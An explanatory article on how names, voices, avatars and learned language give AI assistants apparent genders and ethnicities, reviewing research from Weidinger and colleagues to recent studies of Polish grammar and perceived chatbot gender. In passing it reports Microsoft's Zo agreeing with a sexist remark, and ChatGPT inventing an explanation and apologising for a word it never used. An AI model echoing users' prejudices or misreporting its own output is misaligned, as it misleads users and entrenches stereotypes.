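# Gender and ethnic identity markers in AI outputs: how application design can reinforce stereotypes

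## What identity markers are and how they might cause harm

An identity marker is anything in an AI system's output or presentation from which people infer a gender or an ethnicity. Many of the AI systems that people talk to have such markers. An assistant may have a woman's name and voice, a companion app may show a young face, and a chatbot may write in the English of a particular class or region. Critics worry that these markers, together with the obliging way many such systems talk, reinforce stereotypes about the groups concerned.

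In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, catalogued 21 risks of language models. They illustrated one, "promoting harmful stereotypes by implying gender or ethnic identity", with an invented exchange. A user asks, "Hey Jannine, can you make me a reservation for dinner?" and the reply is "Sure thing Jack, your wish is my command!"

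Different words convey the assistant's gender and its subordination. The only sign of its gender is the name "Jannine", which came with the product and appears in the user's line. The subordination is in the reply, "your wish is my command", a genie's phrase that would be just as servile from an assistant with no name, though it would then have nothing to do with women. The name "Jack" also makes the person giving the orders a man. If the reply were "For what time?", it would no longer be servile, but a woman's name would still belong to an assistant whose whole job is to do as it is told. Weidinger and colleagues object to that link too. In their view, such a product makes assisting look like a job "inherently linked to the female gender".

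### Who decides what

A foundation model is a large AI model that serves as the base for many different products. A company trains it on an enormous amount of text, and often on images and sound. A language model learns to predict how a passage of text continues. Further training, called post-training, tunes it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

Turning such a model into an agent, an AI system that users converse with, takes comparatively little work. An application developer writes instructions describing the persona, the character that the agent is to play, such as "You are Jannine, a cheerful concierge." Users normally do not see these instructions. The developer also names the product, picks a synthetic voice and perhaps adds an avatar, a drawn or animated face or body. So the company that trains the model controls the training data and post-training, while the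 application developer controls the persona, name, voice and avatar. Users can sometimes change a few of these settings. Often one company does both jobs, as Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021.

A chosen marker is one that a developer sets on purpose, such as the name Jannine or a default female voice. An emergent marker is one that nobody specified and that the model produces because of its training, such as when a chatbot with no assigned gender refers to itself as a woman. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction for human-like features in general in *All Too Human?*. They wrote that developers plan names, human voices and appearances, whereas other features are a by-product of training on text that people mostly wrote and filled with accounts of their own lives. In 2020, Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser had attributed the femininity of voice assistants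 entirely to design in *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes*, calling it a bias "not learnt from data, but encoded during the design process". That was fair for assistants whose lines human writers had scripted, but an agent built on a language model can have both kinds of marker.

The difference affects who can fix the problem. Weidinger and colleagues thought that product designers could deal with this risk locally, by making sure that an agent does not seem female and submissive. This is convincing for a name but less so for an emergent marker, because an application developer who never asked for the marker may not notice it and usually has no control over the training that produced it.

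Identity markers include more than names and voices. For gender, Weidinger and colleagues mention language, as when an agent refers to itself as female, and design features such as a gendered product name. For ethnicity, they list the agent's vocabulary, knowledge and vernacular, the product's description or name (Jake suggests a White agent, Darnell a Black one, Antonio a Hispanic one), and how the agent describes itself when a user asks.

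Some markers are hard to classify. Marino (2014) argued in *The Racial Formation of Chatbots* that even text-only chatbots perform an ethnic identity, and that ELIZA, a 1966 program best known for imitating a psychotherapist, did so through its unmarked middle-class English. ELIZA had no training data, so its marker cannot be emergent, yet its programmer may never have thought of the wording as ethnic. In a 2005 survey that Marino ran among chatbot makers, those who preferred text-based bots said by four to one that they had assigned no race or ethnicity, while those who preferred bots with a visible body said by two to one that they had. Makers can evidently choose a bot's words without noticing the marker in them. A scholar's reading of the language cannot establish whether ordinary users notice it.

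### Stereotypes and representational harm

A stereotype is a generalized belief about the traits or roles of a group, applied to its members. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review that sorts harms into types, counts a system as stereotyping when its outputs reflect such beliefs. Under this definition, whether a system stereotypes does not depend on what its developer intended or how the user reacts.

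Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted. Researchers contrast it with allocational harm, which means unfairly denying members of a group a job, a loan or a service. Jannine presumably books dinner equally well for everybody, so any harm the exchange does is representational.

Sources differ on whether a bad depiction of a group is enough to count as a representational harm. Weidinger and colleagues count stereotyping, misrepresenting and demeaning a group as harms in themselves. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), which deals with software that labels images, ties the harm to outputs that can affect people's beliefs about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's standing in society. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) has a stricter test. It separates a system's behaviour from its real-world effects, and counts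 a representational harm only when those effects include entrenching a harmful social hierarchy.

On the depiction view, a transcript of the Jannine exchange is enough evidence of harm. This is not unreasonable, since one can object to a sexist advertisement without survey data. On the entrenchment view, the transcript shows only what the system did, and someone still has to find out how it affected people. Those effects could include changed beliefs, or a woman feeling demeaned when she reads the exchange. The usual complaint that assistants *reinforce* stereotypes is a claim about effects.

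Either the chatbot or the user can introduce a stereotype into a conversation. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) call it the instigator effect when a chatbot itself generates harmful content. They also call this the Tay effect, after a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down in March 2016 for its offensive output. In the yea-sayer effect, the user introduces the harmful content, and the chatbot agrees with it or otherwise fails to respond properly. Their example is Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, which replied "Heck women:(" when a user remarked that women exaggerate the problems they have at work.

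That reply looks mostly inoffensive until one reads the line before it, and a filter for offensive words would probably let it through. Dinan and colleagues concluded that better data and modelling could fix instigation, but that a system can avoid yea-saying only if it recognizes what the user's remark means. They pointed to an earlier experiment in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive text but still responded badly to abuse.

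Weidinger and colleagues borrowed this distinction for agents with an apparent identity. It fits them a little awkwardly because Dinan and colleagues had harmful statements in mind, and nobody in the dinner exchange states anything about women. If the exchange fits any category, it is instigation, since the product supplied both the name and the servility and the user only wanted a table. The yea-sayer version would be a female-voiced agent that plays along when a user makes sexist insults, a behavior that a 2019 UNESCO report on voice assistants criticized.

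### From marker to harm

For Jannine to change how anybody sees women, several things have to happen:

1. The agent carries a marker.
2. The user infers from the marker that the agent has a gender or an ethnicity. This is attribution.
3. Because of that inference, the user treats the agent differently from an otherwise identical one, for example with more warmth or more abuse.
4. Contact with the agent changes how the user judges or treats other people. This is carry-over.

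Each link needs its own evidence, but writers can easily establish an early link and then treat the last one as established too.

Markers are the easiest to study because one can count them. Cercas Curry and colleagues classified 14 chatbots and found that 71 per cent had female voices by default. Their list includes well-known systems from ELIZA to Siri and Alexa, so the figure is not a market share. Weidinger and colleagues note that some stereotypes in generated text are visible in one output, while others appear only in the pattern over many. Similarly, one assistant called Jannine proves very little, since the name would be unremarkable if half of all assistants were called Jack, so some count across products is necessary.

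People often, but not always, attribute an identity to a machine based on such markers. *The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) describes experiments in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured photographs of a humanoid robot to match the skin tones of Black and White people, then asked participants what race the robot was. Depending on the experiment, between 53 and 70 per cent gave the race that matched the colour, and between 7 and 20 per cent chose "does not apply". These figures may overstate how often people attribute race in ordinary use, because participants were asked about it directly. Markers can also conflict. When Cercas Curry and colleagues asked Siri whether it was a woman, it answered "I don't have a gender", but they classed its name and voice as female. Whether users go by the answer or by the name and voice would need to be tested.

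A long line of research on people's tendency to treat computers socially makes it plausible that identity markers affect how people treat an agent, and there is also experimental evidence for this. In *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*, Liao, He and He (2020) randomly assigned 212 people to a counselling chatbot whose persona matched their own race, one whose persona did not, or a control group. Matching affected how close participants felt to the agent, how satisfied they were, how comfortable they felt disclosing things and whether they wanted to continue. Because the assignment was random, this is decent evidence that a marker can change how people treat an agent. It is not evidence of stereotyping, because people can feel closer to an agent that resembles them without holding any belief about what other groups are like.

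Of the possible harms, carry-over from how people treat assistants to how they treat other people is the one most often asserted without evidence. A case study on chatbots from Gendered Innovations, a project hosted at Stanford University, argues that people often treat AI as they treat humans, so if they become accustomed to harassing AI, "this may further endanger women". It supports this with the share of American women who have been raped, which is appalling but has no bearing on whether chatbots make things worse. Elsewhere the case study makes a different claim, that humans who harass AIs may also harass real women. Unlike the claim about habit, this one doesn't make the assistant a cause, since it could be true simply because abusive people harass both.

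The links also need not occur in order. Someone who is always polite to Jannine might still come to associate women with taking orders, just from hearing a woman's voice take them all day. So finding out whether users abuse female-voiced agents would not show whether carry-over occurs.

Researchers' tools mostly suit the start of the chain. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of how people evaluate AI systems for ethical problems, counts 104 measures that signal representational harm. Most are mathematical or statistical, such as the percentage of a system's content that represents each group. Questionnaires and observations of behaviour make up a smaller share of these measures than of those for harms of allocation. A percentage of content can show that outputs are lopsided, but researchers need to study people to find out whether the outputs changed anybody's mind.

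### What "observed" meant in 2021

Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" if it had already occurred, or "anticipated" if further work was needed to show that it occurs in the real world. They labelled the risk of reinforcing stereotypes through gender or ethnic identity markers "observed" and called it "a well-documented problem". They labelled the two risks listed beside it, over-reliance on human-like agents and the exploitation of users' trust, "anticipated".

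The examples of identity markers are mostly about products. Commercial voice assistants were overwhelmingly submissive and female. All five South Korean assistants in one study had female voices, described themselves as beautiful and embraced sexual objectification. Earlier work had made similar points about animated female avatars. The support on ethnicity was thinner and came mainly from Cave and Dihal, who argued that humanoid robots, chatbots, stock images and film characters mostly present intelligent machines as White, and who describe their methods as qualitative. The rest of the passage on ethnicity is about how an agent's ethnicity *may* be implied.

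This evidence documents identity markers and the behaviour that goes with them. None of the findings that Weidinger and colleagues quote measures anyone's views of women or of an ethnic group before and after using an assistant. Cercas Curry and colleagues, whom they cite, had left the influence of gendered assistants on human behaviour to future work. The term "observed" was therefore accurate for the stereotyped products, but it was premature to apply it to the reinforcement of stereotypes, at least for anyone who holds that representational harm requires an effect on the world.

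The label was also partly a forecast. According to the catalogue, most conversational tools in 2021 did not yet run on language models. The observations came from largely scripted assistants, and the catalogue extended them to language models, which had barely reached such products. Three years later, Akbulut and colleagues described human-like cues in conversational AI as rarely programmed in and mostly absorbed from human writing, whereas Siri was coy because a scriptwriter chose to make it so.

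### The agent and the people it writes about

The Jannine example concerns who the agent itself appears to be. A model can also stereotype the people it writes about or draws, which Weidinger and colleagues treat as a separate risk. Their examples include stories generated by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Female-sounding names appeared more often in stories about family and appearance, and the text described those characters as less powerful than the masculine ones. GPT-3 would have written the same stories in an application that gave it no name, voice or face.

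The two problems need different fixes, since renaming Jannine would not change how the stories portray their heroines. The way they could cause harm also differs. A story usually makes a character's gender clear, so readers have little need to attribute one themselves, and they do not give the character orders. If a story changes what a reader thinks of women, it does so through the depiction alone, as a novel or film might. Companion apps blur this distinction because the invented character is also the agent the user talks to.

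## Names, voices and faces that developers choose

A developer can give an agent a gender through its name, voice, face, dialogue and job. Many products use several of these at once, so changing only one often doesn't change the agent's gender.

Names are the easiest identity marker for developers to set. Siri is a Scandinavian woman's name. Amazon says it named Alexa after the ancient library of Alexandria, but Alexa is also a common woman's name. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) note in *Alexa, Google, Siri* that people named Alexa have reported sexist abuse solely because they share the name.

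A developer who sets a default voice chooses for everyone who never opens the settings. In 2019, iPhone owners had to go through three menus to change Siri's voice, according to *I'd blush if I could* (West, Kraut and Chew, 2019), a UNESCO report that is probably the best-known criticism of female assistants. The labels in a voice menu can also carry stereotypes. Samsung first described Bixby's female voice as "chipper" and "cheerful" and its male voice as "assertive" and "confident", but later removed the labels.

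An assistant's script is less visible than its name, voice or face. Companies hired writers from film, television and games to give the early assistants a personality, and some wrote detailed backstories. A Google designer imagined Google Assistant as a young woman from Colorado who had a history degree from Northwestern University and liked kayaking. Few users will ever learn these details, but the writers had a particular kind of woman in mind when they wrote the lines. West and colleagues also report that male versions of assistants use more definite quantities ("one", "five"), while female versions use vaguer ones ("a few", "some") and more personal pronouns. Focus groups found a male voice reading the female script unsettling and untrustworthy. Adding a male voice without changing the script therefore leaves the gendered wording in place.

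The gender of a voice can also depend on the job it does. In Google's advertising for Duplex, a service that phones restaurants to book tables, the assistant that took the user's orders had a female voice and the caller that made requests of the restaurant had a male one. Brokerage firms in Japan used automated female voices to quote share prices and a male voice to confirm the trade.

Ava, a customer-service agent from the software company Autodesk, had a woman's name (officially short for Autodesk Virtual Agent) and the face of a woman in her twenties with full lips and long hair. Its job was to answer complaints, and the magazine Fast Company reported that Autodesk built it to have "bottomless wells of empathy". Renaming it Max would not have removed the stereotype of the patient young woman, because its face, role and manner would have stayed the same.

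Abercrombie and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the name contributes. They collected 39,123 reviews and forum posts about three assistants and used software to find the pronouns people used for the assistants.

| Assistant | Name | Default voice in early 2021 | "She" or "her" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Woman's name | Female | 70–77% | 20–27% |
| Siri | Woman's name | Varied by language | 81% | 11% |
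| Google Assistant | Neutral | Female | 11–37% | 55–80% |

Google Assistant had a female voice by default, as Alexa did, but most of the pronouns used for it were "it". The obvious explanation is the name, since "assistant" is an ordinary noun and "Alexa" is a woman's name, but this was not an experiment and the products differ in other ways. Amazon, Apple and Google all had their products deny having a gender when asked. Alexa answered "I'm female in character" in 2019, but by April 2021 it answered that, as an AI, it did not have a gender. Many of the people writing about Alexa and Siri were evidently not persuaded.

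### How assistants came to be women

Siri launched on American iPhones in October 2011 with a female voice, and Apple added a male option in 2013. Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa both launched in 2014, and in 2019 neither had a male version of its main voice. Microsoft named Cortana after a video game AI that appears as an unclothed woman. Google Assistant launched in 2016 and got a male voice a year later.

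Lesser-known products mostly followed the same pattern, although the size of the majority depends on which systems are counted. The EQUALS Research Group, part of an international partnership on women and technology, looked at 70 voice assistants and found that over two-thirds had only female voices. Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2022), in *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI*, counted 100 conversational systems of all kinds, including many from research papers, and found 37 female, 20 male, 40 genderless and three that offered both. Female systems were therefore a minority of the whole sample, but they made up 65 per cent of the 57 systems with a single gender, which is close to the EQUALS figure. Among eight popular commercial products, which people were most likely to meet, five were female and none was genderless.

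West and colleagues made five charges against female assistants:

1. They reflect, reinforce and spread gender bias, because they present women as docile helpers who answer to a blunt command.
2. They tolerate sexual harassment and verbal abuse. The report takes its title from Siri's old reply to an insult.
3. They blur the line between human and machine voices. As assistants get better at expressing emotion, people may come to expect endless patience from women.
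4. They give servility and stupid mistakes a woman's voice and face.
5. They give short answers without nuance and pass hard questions to something else, such as a web browser.

Some of these charges are much stronger than others. The report gives a plausible mechanism for the first. Calvin Lai, who studies unconscious bias at Harvard, says that the associations people adopt depend on how often they encounter them. This is a general point about learning rather than a finding about assistants. The charge about mistakes assumes that users hear an error by Alexa as an error by a woman, which is possible but needs testing.

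The charge about short answers is the weakest. According to this charge, when Siri passes a question to a browser, a woman is deferring to a higher authority, because people often perceive the browser as masculine. I doubt many people have ever thought about whether a browser such as Internet Explorer has a gender.

Even according to the report, the effect on children and adults is unclear. The complaint is also outdated, since agents built on language models now answer at length.

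The report also cites a survey as a sign that people confuse assistants with real women. Only 8.3 per cent of respondents said they could name a female leader in technology. Half of those gave a name, and a quarter of the names were Siri or Alexa. About one respondent in a hundred therefore named an assistant, and some of them may have been joking.

The South Korean study that Weidinger and colleagues cited gives firmer evidence about the products themselves. Its researchers sorted 1,602 replies by theme and found a subordinate attitude, as well as the sexualization and talk of beauty that Weidinger and colleagues mention. The study had no male-voiced assistants for comparison, so some of the subordination may come from the assistant role, but that role would hardly explain why the assistants described their own beauty.

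### Today's products

In March 2021 Apple stopped choosing a voice for new users of Siri in English, who now pick one when they set up the device. The Independent's *Apple stop using 'female' or 'male' voice by default* explains that the old default varied by country, with American users getting a female voice and British users a male one. Amazon added a male-sounding option for Alexa later that year. University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) states that assistants "almost always default to female" and uses Siri's name as an example, but does not mention the change Apple made nearly five years earlier.

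ChatGPT also has a menu of nine main voices, which OpenAI lists with a name and two adjectives each, such as Cove ("composed and direct") and Maple ("cheerful and candid"). OpenAI labels none of them male or female, and most of the names come from plants or landscapes. But some additional voices have names that mark both gender and ethnicity. Himari is a popular Japanese girls' name, and Bubbie is a Yiddish word for grandmother.

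A neutral name does not make a voice sound neutral. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen*, the company cast and recorded actors for the first five voices, which it launched in September 2023. OpenAI withdrew one of them, Sky, in 2024 after Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced the obliging operating system in the film *Her*, objected that Sky sounded like her.

Other developers still choose a gender openly. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added a companion called Ani, which appears as an anime-style young woman, to its Grok app. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. Diella started as an assistant on the government's website. The title at least breaks the usual link between female agents and low-status jobs, although the costume also marks Diella as ethnically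 Albanian.

### Why companies choose a gender

Amazon says it chose a female voice because customers like it. A representative told Business Insider that the company's research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant, which makes people more likely to use the device for help and for shopping. Apple had given no detailed explanation by 2019. The technology blogger Gruber (2021) guessed that Apple picked the best-sounding voice in each country, which would explain the British default without any theory about gender. West and colleagues also blame the makeup of the teams. In 2017 women held 23 per cent of technical jobs at Apple and 17.5 per cent at Microsoft, and they argue that more women in senior roles would probably have prevented many of the female defaults.

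The evidence does not show that people generally prefer female voices. West and colleagues cite research that most people prefer low-pitched masculine speech, and other research that people prefer the voice of the opposite sex. In the late 1990s, BMW recalled a car in Germany because so many drivers complained about taking directions from a woman. Cercas Curry and colleagues found that most of the people they surveyed preferred a robotic or gender-neutral voice to a recognizably male or female one, though what people say about a hypothetical voice may differ from what they would buy.

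Preferences for male or female agents seem to depend on the job. West and colleagues cite research that found people like a male voice for authoritative statements and a female one for help. In *The effect of gender stereotypes on artificial intelligence recommendations* (2022), people rated a product bought for pleasure more highly when a female agent recommended it than when a male one did. The Asia Business Daily's *People Find It More Comfortable to Talk with Robots* reports a survey of 170 people who were more comfortable with service robots that looked female, though this finding concerns appearance, not voice.

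Amazon could therefore be right that its customers prefer a woman's voice. But if they prefer it because they expect women to assist, the preference comes from the stereotype, so it explains Amazon's decision without addressing the critics' objection.

A second commercial reason is attachment. *Hey Siri, I Love You* (Martin and Mason, 2022) reports five studies of whether people feel closer to gendered technology. The first used 9,767 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners, according to *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (Staloch, 2022). Reviewers who called their vacuum "he" or "she" used more language of attachment. But attachment could easily be the cause, since someone already fond of a vacuum may start calling it "she".

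The other four studies, with 1,013 American participants, included an experiment that addresses this problem. The researchers told people about a self-driving car called Iris, Jasper or Miuu, the last intended to be genderless, and asked how attached they felt to it. People felt more attached to the car when it had a gendered name. Martin and Mason think this happens because stereotyped traits make a product seem more human, and people become attached to things that seem human. Columbia Business School's press release *Hey Siri, I Love You* adds that perceived race and age did not have the same effect.

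Iris and Jasper are ordinary human names and Miuu is not, so some of the effect could come from having a human name at all. Participants still tended to call Miuu "he" or "she", as Reese (2023) reports in *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?*.

Participants applied traditional stereotypes, saying that male voice assistants "got things done" and describing female ones as "helpful". Martin and Mason conclude that gendering technology reinforces stereotypes, and they suspect that companies get most of the benefit while society bears the harm. They showed that people apply stereotypes to gendered products, but not that this reinforces those stereotypes. Their results also give companies a reason to gender a product, but not to make it female, because a male name like Jasper would work as well as a female one like Iris.

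### Separating the voice from the words

If an agent with a woman's voice strikes people as submissive or sexual, the cause could be the voice or the words the developer gives it. Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, tried to separate these two causes using ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices. Customers describe a voice in writing or pick a ready-made one, then supply the words it speaks. In 2025 the company's website featured categories such as "seductive" and "sultry", filled almost entirely with female voices. The company later offered equal numbers of male and female voices in such categories.

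The researchers chose ten of these voices, taking the most popular male or female voice in each category they used. Six were flirtatious, including three female voices, such as "The Parisian temptress", and three male voices, such as "The velvet rogue". The other four, two of each gender, were for informative uses such as reading the news. The flirtatious voices read the suggestive lines from ElevenLabs' website and excerpts from the Rainbow Passage, a bland text about rainbows that speech researchers often use. The informative voices read only the Rainbow Passage.

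The 120 listeners, all living in the United States or Canada, heard 30 clips in random order. For each clip, they chose the three most suitable adjectives from a list of 36. The researchers had sorted the adjectives into five groups (positive, negative, dominant, submissive and sexual) and placed some in two of them. They recruited many listeners attracted to their own gender, a group that such research often leaves out.

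Across all the clips, listeners more often chose dominant and positive adjectives for male voices, and submissive and sexual ones for female voices. They chose negative adjectives about equally often for both. The results for dominant and positive words overlap somewhat, because "confident" counted as both.

The most informative comparison is between the two texts, read by the same flirtatious voices:

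| Voices | Sexual adjectives, flirtatious text | Sexual adjectives, neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57% | 36% |
| Male | 46% | 18% |

Since each voice read both texts, the drop in sexual adjectives shows roughly how much the words contributed. For the male voices, the words accounted for most of the sexual adjectives. Five of the 36 adjectives were sexual, so a listener choosing at random would pick one about 14 per cent of the time, and the 18 per cent for male voices reading about rainbows is not far above that. The female voices kept a much larger share of their sexual adjectives, and for two of the three, listeners most often chose "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate" whichever text the voice read.

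Ross and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs explain the difference. The written descriptions used to generate the voices support this, since all three for the flirtatious female voices included "breathy", whereas the male ones used phrases like "smooth" and "like aged whiskey". Pitch is a less likely explanation for the female voices, which averaged 211 hertz when informative and 205 when flirtatious, while the male voices dropped from 111 to 70. Flirtatious voices of both genders also spoke much more slowly. Accent was another marker, as three of the six flirtatious voices were meant to sound French or "Mediterranean", while the informative ones had American accents.

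Reactions also varied with the listener's gender and sexual orientation. Men attracted only to women were the most likely to choose sexual adjectives for the flirtatious female voices reading flirtatious text, and the least likely to choose negative ones. One man attracted to men, by contrast, compared a clip to "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy".

This comparison does not fully separate voice from words. A synthetic voice may read a suggestive line more suggestively than a line about rainbows, so changing the text may also change the delivery. Listeners also heard each flirtatious voice read both texts, so a voice that had already read the suggestive text might still have seemed seductive when it read the one about rainbows.

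The bigger limitation is the small number of voices. With only three flirtatious voices of each gender, one unusually breathy female voice could account for much of the gap. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between listeners but not between individual voices. Its low p-values therefore suggest that other listeners would judge these ten voices similarly, but provide little evidence about other ElevenLabs voices, let alone those from other companies. The researchers also chose the flirtatious voices because ElevenLabs sold them as flirtatious, so the results for those voices cannot show how people hear the ordinary voice of Siri or ChatGPT.

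## Gender cues that arise in a model's own language

An agent with no human name, voice or face can still seem male or female because of how it writes, even if nobody planned it. A language model learns from its training text which words tend to occur together. When it replies, it uses the conversation so far to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). It then produces one of the more likely tokens and repeats the calculation.

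When a user asks which face cream to buy, the conversation resembles the beauty advice in the model's training text, and women probably wrote most of that advice. The topic therefore gives the agent a role that training has linked to women, and its most likely reply may sound like a woman's, even though neither the user nor the developer mentioned gender.

Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, measured such links in 24 language models across 30 European languages. They used sentences that are neutral in English but often need a gender elsewhere. "I am emotional", for example, is "Som emotívny" in Slovak if a man says it and "Som emotívna" if a woman does. For each pair, they calculated a score:

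score = p(masculine) / (p(masculine) + p(feminine))

Here p is the average probability per token the model gives to that version of the sentence. A score of 0.5 means both versions are equally likely.

A score above 0.5 does not prove stereotyping, because models favour masculine forms in general. These forms are more common in the training text and often take fewer tokens. Rowe and colleagues therefore compared scores for sentences about stereotypically male traits with scores for sentences about stereotypically female ones. If a model averaged 0.6 overall but 0.45 on sentences about being neat, its score for neatness would be 0.15 more feminine than its average.

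All 24 models gave lower scores to the feminine stereotypes than to the masculine ones. They linked women most strongly with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being strong, tough, professional leaders. A few stereotypes did not fit this pattern. For example, the researchers had classed being sexual as a stereotype of men, but sentences about it tended to come out feminine.

Post-training can raise or lower these probabilities. Developers can train a model to deny having a gender, or to stop making crude claims about women. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Do language models have an issue with gender?* reports that early language models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, whereas modern ones refuse to answer.

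But teaching a model to handle direct questions does not necessarily change the associations it relies on elsewhere. When Rowe and colleagues compared models before and after training to follow instructions, the trained versions were not reliably less stereotyped, and some were more so. Larger models also stereotyped more than smaller ones from the same family, presumably because they capture patterns in text better, including stereotypes. These comparisons used neutral sentences followed by phrases like "he said" or "she said", so they show what models associate with men and women, not how an agent describes itself.

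### When grammar requires a gender

The English "I went" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but in Polish a man says "poszedłem" and a woman says "poszłam", so a model writing in Polish has to use one or the other. Many Polish adjectives also mark gender, so an agent that says it is ready must call itself "gotowy" (masculine) or "gotowa" (feminine). Russian also marks gender on past-tense verbs, Hebrew on present-tense verbs and Hindi on many verb forms. Arabic doesn't mark gender on first-person verbs, but it does on adjectives.

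An agent can often avoid marking its gender. The Polish present tense "idę" ("I am going"), for example, is the same for every speaker. Avoiding it is harder when an agent reports what it has just done, as in "I checked" or "I found", and agents that carry out tasks have to do that often.

Polish also defaults to masculine nouns, using them for men, for mixed groups and for people whose gender is unknown. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) notes that models trained on Polish text reproduce this habit. The topic of a conversation can instead lead a model to use feminine forms. Karolina Drożdż, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, gives an example in Krytyka Polityczna's *What gender is ChatGPT?*. ChatGPT describes itself as an artificial intelligence when someone asks about its gender, but when Drożdż asked it in Polish for help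 choosing a cosmetic, it wrote about itself in the feminine. When Drożdż asked why, it answered that Polish speakers often associate feminine forms "with helping and advising", and that the masculine would suit neutral or technical topics.

A model's explanation of why it produced a word is also generated text, and it can be wrong. One ChatGPT subscriber described such a case on OpenAI's forum, in *Complaint Regarding Role Logic Violation in ChatGPT (Plus Subscription)*. ChatGPT was playing a female character in Russian when it used the masculine "нашёл" ("found") while presenting a search result. It then apologized repeatedly for using the feminine "нашла", which it had not used, and explained at length why "нашла" was a mistake.

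Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that a language model has no stable grammatical "I", so it often copies the user's gendered forms or changes gender partway through a conversation. Dawidek connects this to tokenization, which splits Polish words into fragments that are common in writing but don't necessarily match the grammatical endings. However, Dawidek examined only how words are split, and says that the claim about "I" needs a separate study of conversations. Switching may have a simpler cause, since often nothing in a conversation settles the agent's gender, and a change of topic can then be enough to make the other form more likely.

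There seems to be no published count of how often assistants use masculine and feminine forms for themselves in Polish, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi or Russian. Rowe and colleagues covered Polish and Russian, but they scored ready-made sentences rather than an assistant's replies. Someone could make such a count with little effort by asking an assistant a few hundred varied questions in Polish and counting the masculine and feminine endings it uses for itself.

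Most other evidence comes from translation, where "I" usually means a human author. *Gender bias in ChatGPT* recounts a 2012 test in which Google Translate made "I wash the dishes" feminine in Hebrew and "I wash the car" masculine. More recently, Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner, in *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*, had three language models translate Amazon reviews from English into two Slavic languages. A specific instruction to avoid gendered forms reduced the bias, so these models can at least partly avoid choosing a gender when asked.

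Japanese speakers can choose among several words for "I", many of which suggest a gender. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that changing this word could change the gender people perceived in ChatGPT. Even 私 ("watashi"), which the researchers had treated as not clearly gendered, made ChatGPT seem somewhat feminine. They suggest that the word may be too polite to sound neutral, and that ChatGPT's fluent, polite manner may have contributed, though they had not tested this. If they are right, post-training a model to be polite can also make it seem more feminine.

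### Abstract words and masculinity

The gender associations in language models extend beyond words about people. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) examined how 12 language models represent about 40,000 English words and 63,000 phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Each model represents a term as a list of numbers, and terms that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers used word pairs such as "man" and "woman" to define a direction from feminine to masculine, then measured how far along it each term lay.

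In all 12 models, more abstract terms tended to lie nearer the masculine end. Among words for acts of communication, for example, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were concrete and feminine, while "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were abstract and masculine.

The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was weak, at -0.174. Squaring it shows that the two share about 3 per cent of their variation, so you can predict very little about a term's gender association from how abstract it is, and plenty of abstract terms lean feminine. The correlation was only -0.085 for single words (less than 1 per cent of the variation) and -0.252 for phrases (about 6 per cent). With this many terms, even a faint pattern produces a tiny p-value, so the p-values show that the pattern is real, not that it is large. The pattern is more impressive for its consistency, since it mostly survived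 controls for things like word frequency and also appeared in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian.

The 12 models were mainly older ones, such as word2vec and GPT-2, and models built to turn text into numbers for comparison. None was a chatbot. For chat models, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan used existing data from people and three chat models that had been asked for the first words that came to mind after a cue. More abstract cues drew more masculine words. The average correlations were between -0.14 and -0.22 for Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral, and -0.18 for people, so the bias was about as strong in the chat models as in people.

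The study doesn't show that a chatbot sounds like a man when it discusses philosophy, because nobody in it judged the gender of an agent. Such a weak tendency across single terms may also be hard to notice in a paragraph. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan suggest that the link between men and abstraction helps explain why people see AI as male when it reasons and female when it cares for someone. It might, but stereotypes about who does which job would explain this just as well.

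### What people notice in a chat

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, asked people to judge the gender of agents. In October 2026, 1,060 American adults each had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, which gave 5,264 usable conversations. Participants were told they were talking to an AI. For each chat, the researchers randomly picked one of seven levels of gender and put it in the model's hidden instructions, without examples of how each level should sound. They also randomly set the topic to commuting, relationships, sports or nothing in particular. Afterwards, participants rated the agent on the same seven-point scale and explained their choice.

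| Level in the instructions | Mean rating by participants |
|---|---|
| 0: very masculine | 1.76 |
| 1: moderately masculine | 1.98 |
| 2: slightly masculine | 2.27 |
| 3: neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 |
| 4: slightly feminine | 3.52 |
| 5: moderately feminine | 3.88 |
| 6: very feminine | 4.27 |

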